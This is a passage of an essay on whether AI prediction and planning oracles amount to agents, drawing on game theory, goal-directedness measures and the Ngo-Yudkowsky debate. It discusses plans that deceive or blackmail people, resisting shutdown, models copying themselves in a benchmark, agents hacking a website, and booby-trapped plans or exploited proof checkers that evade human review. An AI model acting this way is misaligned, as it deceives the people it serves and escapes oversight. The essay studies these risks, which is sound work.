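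Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, averaging a score of 25.8% to their 12.4%, and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. These results reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the planning improved the forecasts. Jacob and colleagues measured that in a version of Diplomacy without messages. Planning that stayed close to human play predicted people's moves about as well as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much.

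### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Chess and Diplomacy programs each predict people in one game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict people's choices in any experiment that someone can describe in words. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and used them to adjust Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. The resulting model, Centaur, adds new weights equal to only 0.15% of Llama's.

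Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the actual choices of people whose records it had not seen, compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialized models and 56% for the unadjusted Llama. It did better than the specialized models in every comparison but one, and it also predicted people's choices in some kinds of experiment that were missing from its training.

One experiment separates people who plan from people who don't. A player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other, and then looks for treasure where the ship lands. Suppose ship A makes a rare trip to ship B's planet and the player finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever worked will take ship A again, while someone who plans will take ship B, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people mostly repeat, some mostly plan, and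 some mix the two. The players that Binz and colleagues simulated with Centaur varied in the same way.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for judging a spaceship by where it is likely to go. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur models behavior without cognition, so it cannot explain how people think. That is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but an oracle only has to forecast behavior correctly. The lack of an explicit mechanism also doesn't show that Centaur does no planning, since the Sokoban network plans without having been given one.

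Centaur's skill is specific to people. In a task where participants guess how another player will act in economic games, it was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about an artificial player. People who had taken part in the original study were also better at predicting humans. An oracle that learned only from human records might be bad at forecasting a market in which AI systems do much of the trading.

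### When the other player is predicting too

The stone game is easy to analyze partly because the pile runs out, so the players' reasoning about each other has to end. In other games it can go on forever. Suppose the same striker and goalkeeper face each other in repeated penalty kicks. The goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the ball goes, and the striker wants to shoot to the side the goalkeeper doesn't dive to.

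The goalkeeper might start with a list of strikers he could be facing, such as one who always shoots left and one who alternates. He then does best by watching for a pattern. But a striker facing a goalkeeper who watches for patterns does best by setting one up and then breaking it, and no striker on the list does that. If the goalkeeper adds pattern-breakers to the list, his own best approach changes, and the striker has a new reason to do something the goalkeeper hasn't allowed for.

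In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in such repeated games eventually predict each other well if each gives some probability, however small, to what the other is really doing. This condition, which game theorists call a "grain of truth", is hard to meet. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, under fairly mild assumptions about which strategies players consider, players who respond optimally to their beliefs end up using strategies that were not included in the beliefs.

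Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a stronger conclusion in 2001 for players who don't know exactly what their opponents want. They described games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning method they use. When a player acts on a prediction, the opponent sees the action and may then act differently, which makes the prediction wrong.

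*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gets around the obstacle with a reflective oracle, an imaginary mathematical device that answers questions about what computer programs will do, including programs that consult it. It is not an AI system. A program can query it, for instance, about whether some program will output "left" with a probability above one half. The device must answer yes if the probability is higher than that and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly one half, the device may answer at random.

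Random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a robot striker asks an oracle whether it is more likely than not to shoot left, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the answer were always yes, the robot would always shoot right, and if it were always no, the robot would always shoot left, so either answer would be wrong. But if the answer is yes half the time, the robot shoots left exactly half the time, which is the only case where random answers are allowed.

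When a player is uncertain about other programs that use this device, its best response is also a program that uses the device. Each player's list can therefore include the others, even when all of them are equally powerful reasoners.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the solution and uses it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behavior. An oracle whose forecasts people read would need something similar, because its answers are part of the world it is predicting. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce guesses at the device's answers that eventually stop changing, although nobody can tell when they have. So the result proves that mutual prediction is consistent, but it doesn't provide a practical way to do it. The difficulty is greatest when the predictors reason equally well. An oracle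 predicting people who reason two steps ahead faces much less of it, unless they have read the forecast.

### Whether predicting a planner means being one

Bengio and colleagues argue that modeling agents such as humans "does not require the modeler themselves to be an agent". Yudkowsky's earlier essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) is about how difficult prediction is. He asks readers to imagine a web page that lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a language model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it, and a model trained to predict human writing is not limited to the ability of the writers.

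Both claims can be true, because Yudkowsky's is about how much a predictor may have to work out, and Bengio and colleagues' is about what it does with the result. Cicero's design separates the two. It works out good moves for each player, such as England or Turkey, from that player's interests, and uses its own interests only when it picks its own action. If Meta removed the messages and that last step, the rest of the program would still plan for the other players, but it would only print forecasts.

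A commenter on Bengio and colleagues' summary of their proposal points out that an agent's choice of output depends on how people will respond to it. An oracle selects its answers by something like truth, which doesn't depend on how people respond. "If you take two stones, you will lose to a perfect player" is correct whether or not the player who hears it goes on to take two. The oracle finds this answer by running a search directed at the opponent's goal rather than a goal of its own.

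Another commenter doubts that the separation would last in a very capable system. A system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents get what they want, and that knowledge might "jump the gap" to its own behavior. For example, a model trained to predict deceptive agents might come to treat itself as one. Neither commenter offers an experiment. The Maia-2 results support the idea that a predictor holds more knowledge than it shows, but researchers had to retrain or alter the network to bring that knowledge out. The results are not evidence that a predictor starts to use such knowledge for its own purposes.

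The separation between predicting and planning is weakest when the forecast is itself a plan. If a patient asks a language model for advice and it writes what a good doctor would probably write, the patient can follow that advice whether or not the model has the doctor's goal.

How much planning such a forecast takes depends on the expert. Past cases may be enough to predict what a real surgeon would do, but a patient could ask, "What would a doctor who never made a mistake do to cure me?" The oracle has no records of such a doctor. If nobody has cured the disease, the oracle would have to find a cure to answer accurately.

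## What a planner lacks that an agent has

An oracle that found a new cure would have done all the planning that premises 1 to 3 describe, but the patient would still need to be treated. According to premise 4, adding the means to carry out the plan produces an agent. But besides a route planner and a steering motor, a driverless taxi tracks its position after each turn and keeps the same destination until it arrives. Some agents also start work without a request, and choose what they say for its effect on the listener. A planner that only answers questions can lack all of these features, so whether premise 4 holds depends on which of them an agent needs and how hard they are to add.

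### Asking for the next move

Suppose a man wants to get his blood pressure below 130, and has an oracle that remembers nothing between questions. Once a month he types in his reading, his symptoms and the pills he takes, and asks what he should change to get below 130 safely. Then he does what the answer says. With invented figures, it might go like this:

| Month | Reading | Symptoms | Answer |
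|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 162 | None | Start drug A at 5 mg |
| 1 | 147 | None | Raise drug A to 10 mg |
| 2 | 138 | Swollen ankles | Go back to 5 mg and add drug B |
| 3 | 127 | None | Change nothing |

Each answer is ordinary advice, but together they brought his blood pressure down and dealt with a side effect that the earlier answers had not foreseen. The oracle chose the actions, and the man carried them out and observed the results, so the pair fits the definition of an agent. He could also automate his part. An automatic cuff could take the readings, a machine could dispense the pills, and a short program with no medical knowledge could send the same question every month and pass on the answer.

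This is the conversion that Bengio and colleagues warn about. A commenter on their summary gave a chess example, in which an AI trained to classify moves by quality would become an agent as soon as people labeled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is already nearly this system, since it rates each legal move and a few lines of ordinary software play the highest-rated one.

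Changing one part of the blood pressure system at a time shows where its goal is. If the man switches to another oracle of equal skill, his blood pressure still ends up below 130. If he changes "130" to "150" in the program's question, the same oracle stops adjusting his pills after a month. So most of the goal is in the question. The rest is in the oracle, because the question included the word "safely" but didn't mention ankles, and the oracle had to judge how bad swollen ankles are.

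An experiment with a language model suggests that an oracle's learned tendencies can matter, as well as the question it is asked. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress. An oracle trained on records in which doctors kept adding drugs might likewise tend to recommend more drugs, whatever the question said.

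### What is easy to add

Of the things a planner lacks, premise 4 mentions only actuators, which are easy to add. By one loose definition, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), an agent doesn't even need them. A machine with no outputs can count as acting if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as those of something solving a decision problem, though its actions then exist only in that interpretation.

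The effects matter more for safety. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a researcher's essay about AI systems that use software tools, gives four criteria for when advice becomes an act: the system can change something outside itself, it chooses the means, the consequences are hard to undo, and they matter to people. The blood pressure oracle chose the means from the start, and the pill dispenser lets it change something outside itself.

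Premise 4 leaves out observation, which lets the system correct mistakes and greatly reduces the planning needed. If each of 12 monthly readings could turn out three ways, a plan written in advance would have to cover 531,441 possible sequences of results. Someone who reports each result and asks again needs only 12 answers. The results can come from a thermometer, a camera or a patient typing them in.

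A goal that lasts from one question to the next is also easy to supply. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most current systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals across interactions. In the blood pressure system, the program keeps the goal by repeating it. A goal also doesn't have to originate in the system that pursues it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal, hacking the website Hugging Face, that came from another AI agent rather than a human.

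A planner needs only a timer to have initiative. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats initiative, or starting goal-directed behavior without waiting for an instruction, as one form that agency can take. It can't be essential to agency, since a plumber who waits for customers to call is still an agent. But it matters for safety, because an oracle that answers only when asked does nothing between questions, and a timer removes that limit.

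None of this equipment makes the oracle choose its answers for their effects. It could answer the month 2 question the same way whether or not anyone was going to take the pills. Repeated questions can produce something similar, though. If the man asks for the best plan for the whole year, that plan relies on later readings and answers, so it should tell him to keep the cuff charged and go on consulting the oracle. This is sensible advice for him, but for a goal that other people might want to stop, the best plan could include preventing them from switching the system off, even if the oracle has no wish to keep running.

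### A planner for hypothetical situations

In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much changes when a planner is turned into an agent. Ngo described a planner that returns a plan for whatever situation someone describes, real or not. He thought it was consequentialist only in the sense that its plans would work if somebody in that situation followed them, whereas an agent pursues goals in its own situation.

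Yudkowsky granted that this planner might be less dangerous, though still dangerous, but he doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection favored animals that left many descendants but didn't produce animals that explicitly aim to leave as many as possible. Training on hypothetical situations might similarly produce a planner that cares about more than hypothetical situations. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill the operators of an imaginary laboratory might kill the operators of a real one. Soares expected some listeners to object that the planner would still only describe its plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command" away from being dangerous.

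He is right that little separates a planner from an agent. The blood pressure program is longer than one line, but it is trivial to write compared with building the oracle. Anyone who builds an excellent planner for hypothetical situations has therefore built most of a dangerous agent and needs to guard it accordingly.

But the shell command changes only what happens to the planner's output, not how the planner chooses it. Suppose a user describes a real hospital whose chief doctor opposes the most effective treatment. The planner might return a plan in which somebody misleads her. The plan would list this openly as step three, because the planner scores each plan as if people carry it out, and hiding a step would not raise the score. An agent that scores its own messages by their effects would have a reason to hide step three from anyone likely to object. Ngo's distinction therefore matters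 while someone reads the plan, but once the shell command is in place nobody does, so the deception goes ahead.

Ngo then asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky had already said that the line between solving the problem and managing the people exists only in our description of the AI. He replied that a system designing microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Yudkowsky's points are both good ones about a system that scores its outputs by all their effects. But a planner that assumes people will follow the plan gains nothing by thinking about how to manipulate them into it, so it has no reason to spend even 1% of its time on that.

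Neither man had evidence about which kind training tends to produce. The Sokoban network is weak evidence for Ngo's view, since it plans for whatever level it is given and shows no sign of aiming at anything else. But it has no way to represent the people who run it, so it could hardly have learned to manipulate them.

### Answers chosen for truth or for effect

Another commenter on the Scientist AI summary wrote that an oracle becomes an agent if anyone acts on its advice at all. The reply used the distinction mentioned earlier between outputs that depend on how people will respond and answers chosen because they are true.

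Suppose the code of the ten-wheel lock is 4071938226 and the owner reads numbers from right to left. An oracle that answers truthfully prints 4071938226. She dials 6228391704, and the lock stays shut. A system that chooses its output to get the lock open prints 6228391704, which is false, but she dials it in reverse and the lock opens.

"The best plan for X" can be a truthful answer in this sense. It is the action whose outcome scores highest if somebody takes it, regardless of how the reader responds to the answer. In the earlier example of the diet and the pill, "the diet" is therefore correct even for a patient who will ignore it.

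The commenter's defense of oracles has two gaps, however. The first is that many plans are often equally good, so an oracle could choose among them by some other standard without ever giving a wrong answer. In the earlier example, 100,000 of the ten billion possible plans worked, and an oracle could correctly name any of them. The second is a related worry that a commenter raised about Bengio and colleagues' design. Several models of the world might fit the data equally well, each giving consistent but different answers to every question.

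The other gap is that some questions are about the effects of their own answers. If a patient asks, "Which sentence, if you said it to me, would be most likely to cure me?", the correct reply in the diet example is the frightening lie, because it leads to the most cures. In giving that reply, the oracle answers a factual question truthfully and also chooses words for their effect on the listener. Few patients would ask this, but a developer who trains an oracle by checking whether patients got better after reading its answers is in effect asking that question every time.

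The commenter who defended oracles similarly argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when the training signal depends more on outcomes, when those outcomes take longer to play out, and when more of the world lies between the system and the outcome. Training on a company's share price over several years is one extreme, and scoring each answer directly is the other. A third commenter replied that agency is useful, so a system at the safer end might need more computation to become as capable, and the extra computation might bring back some of the agency. Nobody in the thread knew how to calculate the net effect.

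Removing live feedback does not always remove a system's incentive to influence people. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) discuss a proposal to score an online content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it has no reason to change people's opinions. They point out that if developers built the user model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, the system's choices would still depend on how recommendations influence people. An oracle trained to please a model of a patient could have the same problem.

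### Definitions that disagree

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares, with cheese usually on the right. The mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it learned that it now slipped three-quarters of the time, it would set off to the left to end up on the right. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

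Kenton and colleagues also test whether a system adapts for the sake of an outcome by cutting the link between its output and that outcome. For the oracle, this means supposing that nobody will ever see its answers and then changing which drug works. An oracle that chose its answers for their effect on the patient would no longer have a reason to change them, while one that aimed at accuracy would change its answer anyway, so by this test it was never trying to cure the patient. It can still count as an agent that is trying to be accurate if the modeler includes accuracy as a variable, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables.

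The closest match to an oracle and its user in Kenton and colleagues' paper is actor-critic, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model treats them as two agents. The critic aims to predict accurately and the actor aims to follow the critic's advice, so neither directly pursues the reward. A coarser model treats them as one agent that does pursue the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models correct. They reject a third, which treats the critic as the only agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. In the same way, premise 4 is true of a truthful oracle and an obedient user, who together pursue the user's goal.

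By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, since it would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a network produced by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training has stopped, though the training process is. This fits the chess networks better than it fits language models, which may change their advice without further training when a person tells them that a drug no longer works.

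Other definitions use different criteria. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues, and its conditions include specifying actions toward an objective and having a model of what those actions lead to. A planner can meet both of these by itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's definition, in which agents perform goal-directed actions "with limited external control". The oracle would not meet that definition when the man types his own questions, but the whole system might meet it with the automatic program.

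One can also split agency into wanting an outcome, knowing the situation, choosing a plan and carrying it out, rather than judging it as all or nothing. When someone has a house built, the client wants it, a surveyor knows the ground, an architect plans and a builder builds. In the blood pressure system, the question specifies the desired outcome, the cuff measures the patient's blood pressure, the oracle chooses a plan and the dispenser carries it out. Planning doesn't require wanting the result. A fire inspector can work out how an arsonist would burn a building down without wanting it to burn. However, developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it aims of its own, which could distort its plans.

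### Measuring goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Towers of two random blocks average 16 cm. If tests of the model's measuring ability suggest its towers should average 17.6 cm, but they average 16.8 cm, its goal-directedness score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the expected gain, which is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. In Everitt and colleagues' tests in spring 2025, most models scored below 1, often because they didn't measure the blocks enough times. Those models are now old, but the measure is still informative about oracles.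 In one task, the model only has to state how to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. A system with no actuators could score 1 on that task, so this kind of goal-directedness doesn't separate agents from planners.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. If a mouse with two ways to go heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

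0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19,

and if it always does, the score is ln 2, about 0.69. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect.

An oracle that always prints the right code for any ten-wheel lock it is asked about scores ln 10¹⁰, about 23, for the goal of printing correct codes. If the owners dial what they read, it also scores 23 for the goal of opening locks. If nobody reads its answers, its score for opening locks falls to 0, while its score for correct codes is still 23. If the owners read the codes from right to left, its score for opening locks is also about 0. So the measure can distinguish aiming to give true answers from aiming to bring about an outcome, but only in cases where the two aims would produce different answers.

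*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure is objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Someone who watches a mouse run to some cheese can't tell whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. An oracle that aims to cure patients and an oracle that aims to have patients say they are cured will look the same until someone finds a case where they behave differently. The paper adds that the calculations become intractable when two systems react to each other, as an adviser and a patient might. This is a strong objection to giving an oracle one score for how much of an agent it is. It is weaker against comparing two goals already spelled out, as with the lock.

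*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades different parts of agency separately. The top grade for foresight goes to systems that reliably forecast several branching possibilities, and the top grade on another scale goes to systems that sustain self-directed agency across contexts. A planning oracle could score at the top of the foresight scale and near the bottom of the other.

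Behavior alone can mislead these measures, so Arghal and colleagues also looked inside their grid-crossing model. They trained probes to read from its activity where it seemed to place itself and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this internal map, so many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. The evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban network, because editing the model's activity changed its moves only when done at every layer at once. Still, a similar probe might show whether an oracle giving medical advice, as it chooses its words, is representing what the treatment will do or how the patient will react to hearing about it.

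## What it changes to have people read the plan first

Even if all four premises are true, and an oracle asked how to cure a disease chooses its answer much as an agent chooses an action, the patient can still refuse to take the pills it recommends. Karnofsky thought in 2012 that this makes most of the difference. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that he had tried to describe precisely what and how much people gain from having a person approve an AI's suggestions, but hadn't made much progress.

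We can estimate part of the effect of having people read the plan first with simple arithmetic. Suppose one in 10,000 possible plans for a goal would work, and a careful reader approves 90% of the plans that would work and 1% of those that wouldn't.

| How the planner picks the plans it shows | Plans shown that would work | Plans approved that would work |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01% | 0.9% |
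| By predicted outcome, and it is right half the time | 50% | 98.9% |
| By whether this reader will approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The reader is equally careful in every row. If the planner picks plans by outcome, her check raises the chance of success from about 50% to 98.9%. That figure is optimistic, because it assumes that she spots a skilled planner's mistakes as easily as anyone else's. If the planner picks plans by whether she will approve them, she approves every plan it shows her, and more than 99 in 100 of them fail.

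### What the planner selects for

Designers have to choose what a planner scores, and this choice is the criterion problem. Yudkowsky pictured the planner as a program with a webcam for input, a monitor for output, and a score computed from some mixture of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. The designers might score the outcome, the reader's approval, or how accurately the reader understands what will happen.

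All three can go wrong for Yudkowsky's patient, who asks how to get rid of his disease most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best drug cures 60% of patients and makes all of them sick for a month. This patient takes whatever the oracle recommends. If it tells him he will soon die, he takes his own life, as in the 2012 example.

| The oracle's reply | Disease gone | Patient approves of the reply | What he expects comes true |
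|---|---|---|---|
| "This drug will make you sick for a month and probably cure you." | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| "This drug will cure you, and you will feel fine." | 60% | 95% | 0% |
| "You will die soon, whatever you do." | 100% | 5% | 100% |

The honest reply does not score highest on outcome, approval or accurate understanding. A planner that scores the outcome tells the patient he will die, because believing this kills him, and his death removes the disease more reliably than the drug does. A planner that scores approval promises a painless cure. A planner that scores accurate understanding also tells him he will die, because that prediction comes true once he believes it, while the honest reply leaves him with an expectation that is right only 60% of the time.

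Yudkowsky read the example as a warning about scoring accuracy. He added that a planner scored only on good results might tell people something false if acting on it would lead to a good result. He also said that a planner scored on people's happiness would push them to take drugs.

The outcome and accuracy scores are easy to repair. Designers who score outcomes can count the patient's survival. Designers who score accuracy can have the planner commit to its forecast for the drug before it writes anything, then score the reply by how closely the patient's beliefs match that forecast. Announcing his death would then score badly, since the forecast gives him a 60% chance of recovery. The approval score has no similar repair because it measures the reader's reaction. Designers can only give the reader more time, more help or better training.

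Yudkowsky expected that whenever somebody replaced an English description of a planning oracle with exact mathematics, a specialist would be able to show how the mathematics went wrong, though he didn't say that any particular failure was certain. The repaired accuracy score partly answers him, but it still requires an explanation the patient can follow.

### Plans that nobody can follow

A commentator might explain one of Deep Blue's pawn moves as keeping a rook out. That explanation could be true and understandable to a player, but it covers only a few of the billions of lines in the program's search tree. The move is good because none of the opponent's other replies works either, and no short explanation can show that. The player could propose some replies and see how the computer answers them, but this would test only a small sample.

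Yudkowsky's medical version is harder to check. An oracle says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People can't tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold into the shape the oracle describes, so they have to trust the oracle or run experiments.

Designers might respond by requiring plans that people can understand. They could restrict the planner to plans that people can follow, but that rules out many of the plans that made it worth building. Or they could let it keep its best plan and score it on whether readers feel they understand, which amounts to scoring it on their approval. A stricter test would ask the reader to predict, for example, what happens when a patient misses a dose or turns out to be pregnant. Correct predictions would show that she understands those parts of the plan, but the test can't reveal a danger that nobody thought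 to ask about.

People may also stop reading the plans. Karnofsky had argued that practically all software could work by making suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that most of it doesn't. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people leave themselves out of decisions wherever their advice does more harm than good. A reader who has approved a thousand good plans has little reason to study the next one closely, even if it is the one that matters.

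### Whether the danger is in the plans

In the conversation that Arnold reconstructs in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth says that few plans for curing cancer would work. He thinks most of those that would work include acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any hard goal, and that most ways of acquiring power are bad for people. "Get whatever helps" takes little information to specify, while a list of everything people care about takes a great deal, so few power-seeking plans would happen to protect all of those things. On this view, the danger is already in the list of plans before any system has chosen one or acted on it.

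Arnold imagines a thoughtful researcher who proposes to read each plan and throw away the unfriendly ones. He replies that she may not be able to recognize them, and that she would have to read a great many plans before finding a good one. He isn't sure whether it would help to train the oracle to produce only reasonable-seeming plans, since those might be deceptive. That training would amount to moving from the second row of the first table to the third.

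Wentworth's claim is about proportions, but nobody has counted the plans, and the proportion depends on which plans are included. Doctors can now cure most cases of testicular cancer and childhood leukemia. Under the plans that led to those cures, researchers acquired resources by applying for grants and hiring staff, but they didn't seize anything. An oracle that learned from human writing would start from plans like these. Wentworth's argument gets stronger as goals get harder and the search moves away from anything people have tried.

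In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, which tests what language models propose when given a goal and a situation. Another model judges whether each reply pursues things like avoiding shutdown or escaping oversight. In one case, a model that was supposed to make money began copying itself. Models trained mainly with rewards for solving problems pursued such aims more often than models trained mainly on human ratings.

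This shows that some models' plans contain power-seeking steps. It is weak evidence that most do, because the researchers wrote the prompts to bring such steps out, and the models are now old. To test Wentworth's claim directly, researchers could ask for plans for goals of increasing difficulty, from selling out a school play to overtaking the market leader in a crowded industry. They could then measure what share of the steps would give the planner or its user more control than the goal needs. If Wentworth is right, that share should rise with difficulty even when the prompts don't encourage such steps.

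### Replacing "cure cancer" with something else

Ngo's chess objection was one item in a longer test. He suggested rereading Arnold's post with "cure cancer" replaced by each of these:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem
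- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for every goal. Ngo thought it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem, and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. So something about the goal itself must help determine whether a system that can achieve it is dangerous, and Arnold's post doesn't explain whether the argument works for cancer.

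One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, while founding a company is both hard and entangled with the world. A reply accepted this but asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times as much. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought that building a company to sell a real product against established competitors must be above it. A program that only plays the stock market might make a billion dollars, he said, but building such a company takes a system that can outwit its competitors, which he thought is close to one that can outwit people in general.

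Others doubted that asking an oracle for a plan is safe even in chess. One commenter wrote that the plan most likely to beat the grandmaster might be to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. He would realize that the player knows about his affair and would lose on purpose. Blackmail could be the better plan because it protects against bad luck, and no sequence of chess moves can do that.

Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would do the task better, but replied that doing it very well doesn't require one. He said he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, not the strongest imaginable one. Blackmail is the best answer only if the player asks for the plan with the highest chance of success. If he would accept a 95% chance, ordinary chess is enough.

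Ngo also argued that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. Ngo hoped that the first AI systems to do groundbreaking science would have the opposite imbalance, and be much worse at taking over the world than at science.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One of Ngo's hypothetical examples became real in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis describes where a certain function equals zero, which tells mathematicians how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In his statement, much of which appears in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work toward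 a promising situation and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and no paper that people could read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their checks, set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), were these:

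1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accept the proof.

People had to read only the statement, which is short. Everyone can now rely on the proof, although nobody has followed all of it. An independent guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps the argument in 14 components and summarizes it in three sentences. A mathematician can follow the summary, but the difficulty is in one estimate, and the reason to believe that estimate is that the checkers accepted the code. Deep Blue raised the same problem, but here people can get around it. They can trust a result they don't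 understand if they can state the goal exactly and a machine can test whether it has been reached, but the disease question meets neither condition.

The proof supports Ngo's guess that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI given the same assignment turns the solar system into computing material. Nothing like that happened here. Anthropic has also described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a related result, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

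But the proof doesn't show that an oracle could have done the same, since Claude worked with an expert for months and did more than answer a question. The proof also gives little evidence about goals that are entangled with the world. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence needed might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Claude also wasn't designed to be the lopsided system that Ngo hoped for. It is a general model, and we can't learn from a proof whether it is much worse at gaining power than at mathematics.

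Yudkowsky drew a darker conclusion from the news. He said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI, and he compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He reasoned that the methods should make AI very good at anything somebody can definitely test, including making better AI. This is compatible with Ngo's point. A trial can test, though slowly, whether a cancer treatment cures patients, but not whether a plan for curing cancer is also harmless to everyone else over the next 20 years, which is what a reader of the plan would most want to know.

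### Three accidents

In a comment on the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what could go wrong when people ask an AI only for a plan to build microscopic machines. He set aside the possibility that someone else would misuse a similar AI and described two kinds of accident.

One danger is a booby trap, a plan that seems to be for the machines but does something else when people carry it out. Readers could catch this if they understood the plan thoroughly, even if they couldn't have come up with it themselves. Byrnes thought it risky to count on that. Without that understanding, he wrote, people need to be confident that the AI was trying to make the plan they asked for, which means solving the whole alignment problem.

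Mathematicians faced a mild version of this with Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug to produce something that only looks like a proof. Breitner has never seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. He still wrote a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof, and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not run. Advice about a disease, by contrast, can't be fully tested without following it.

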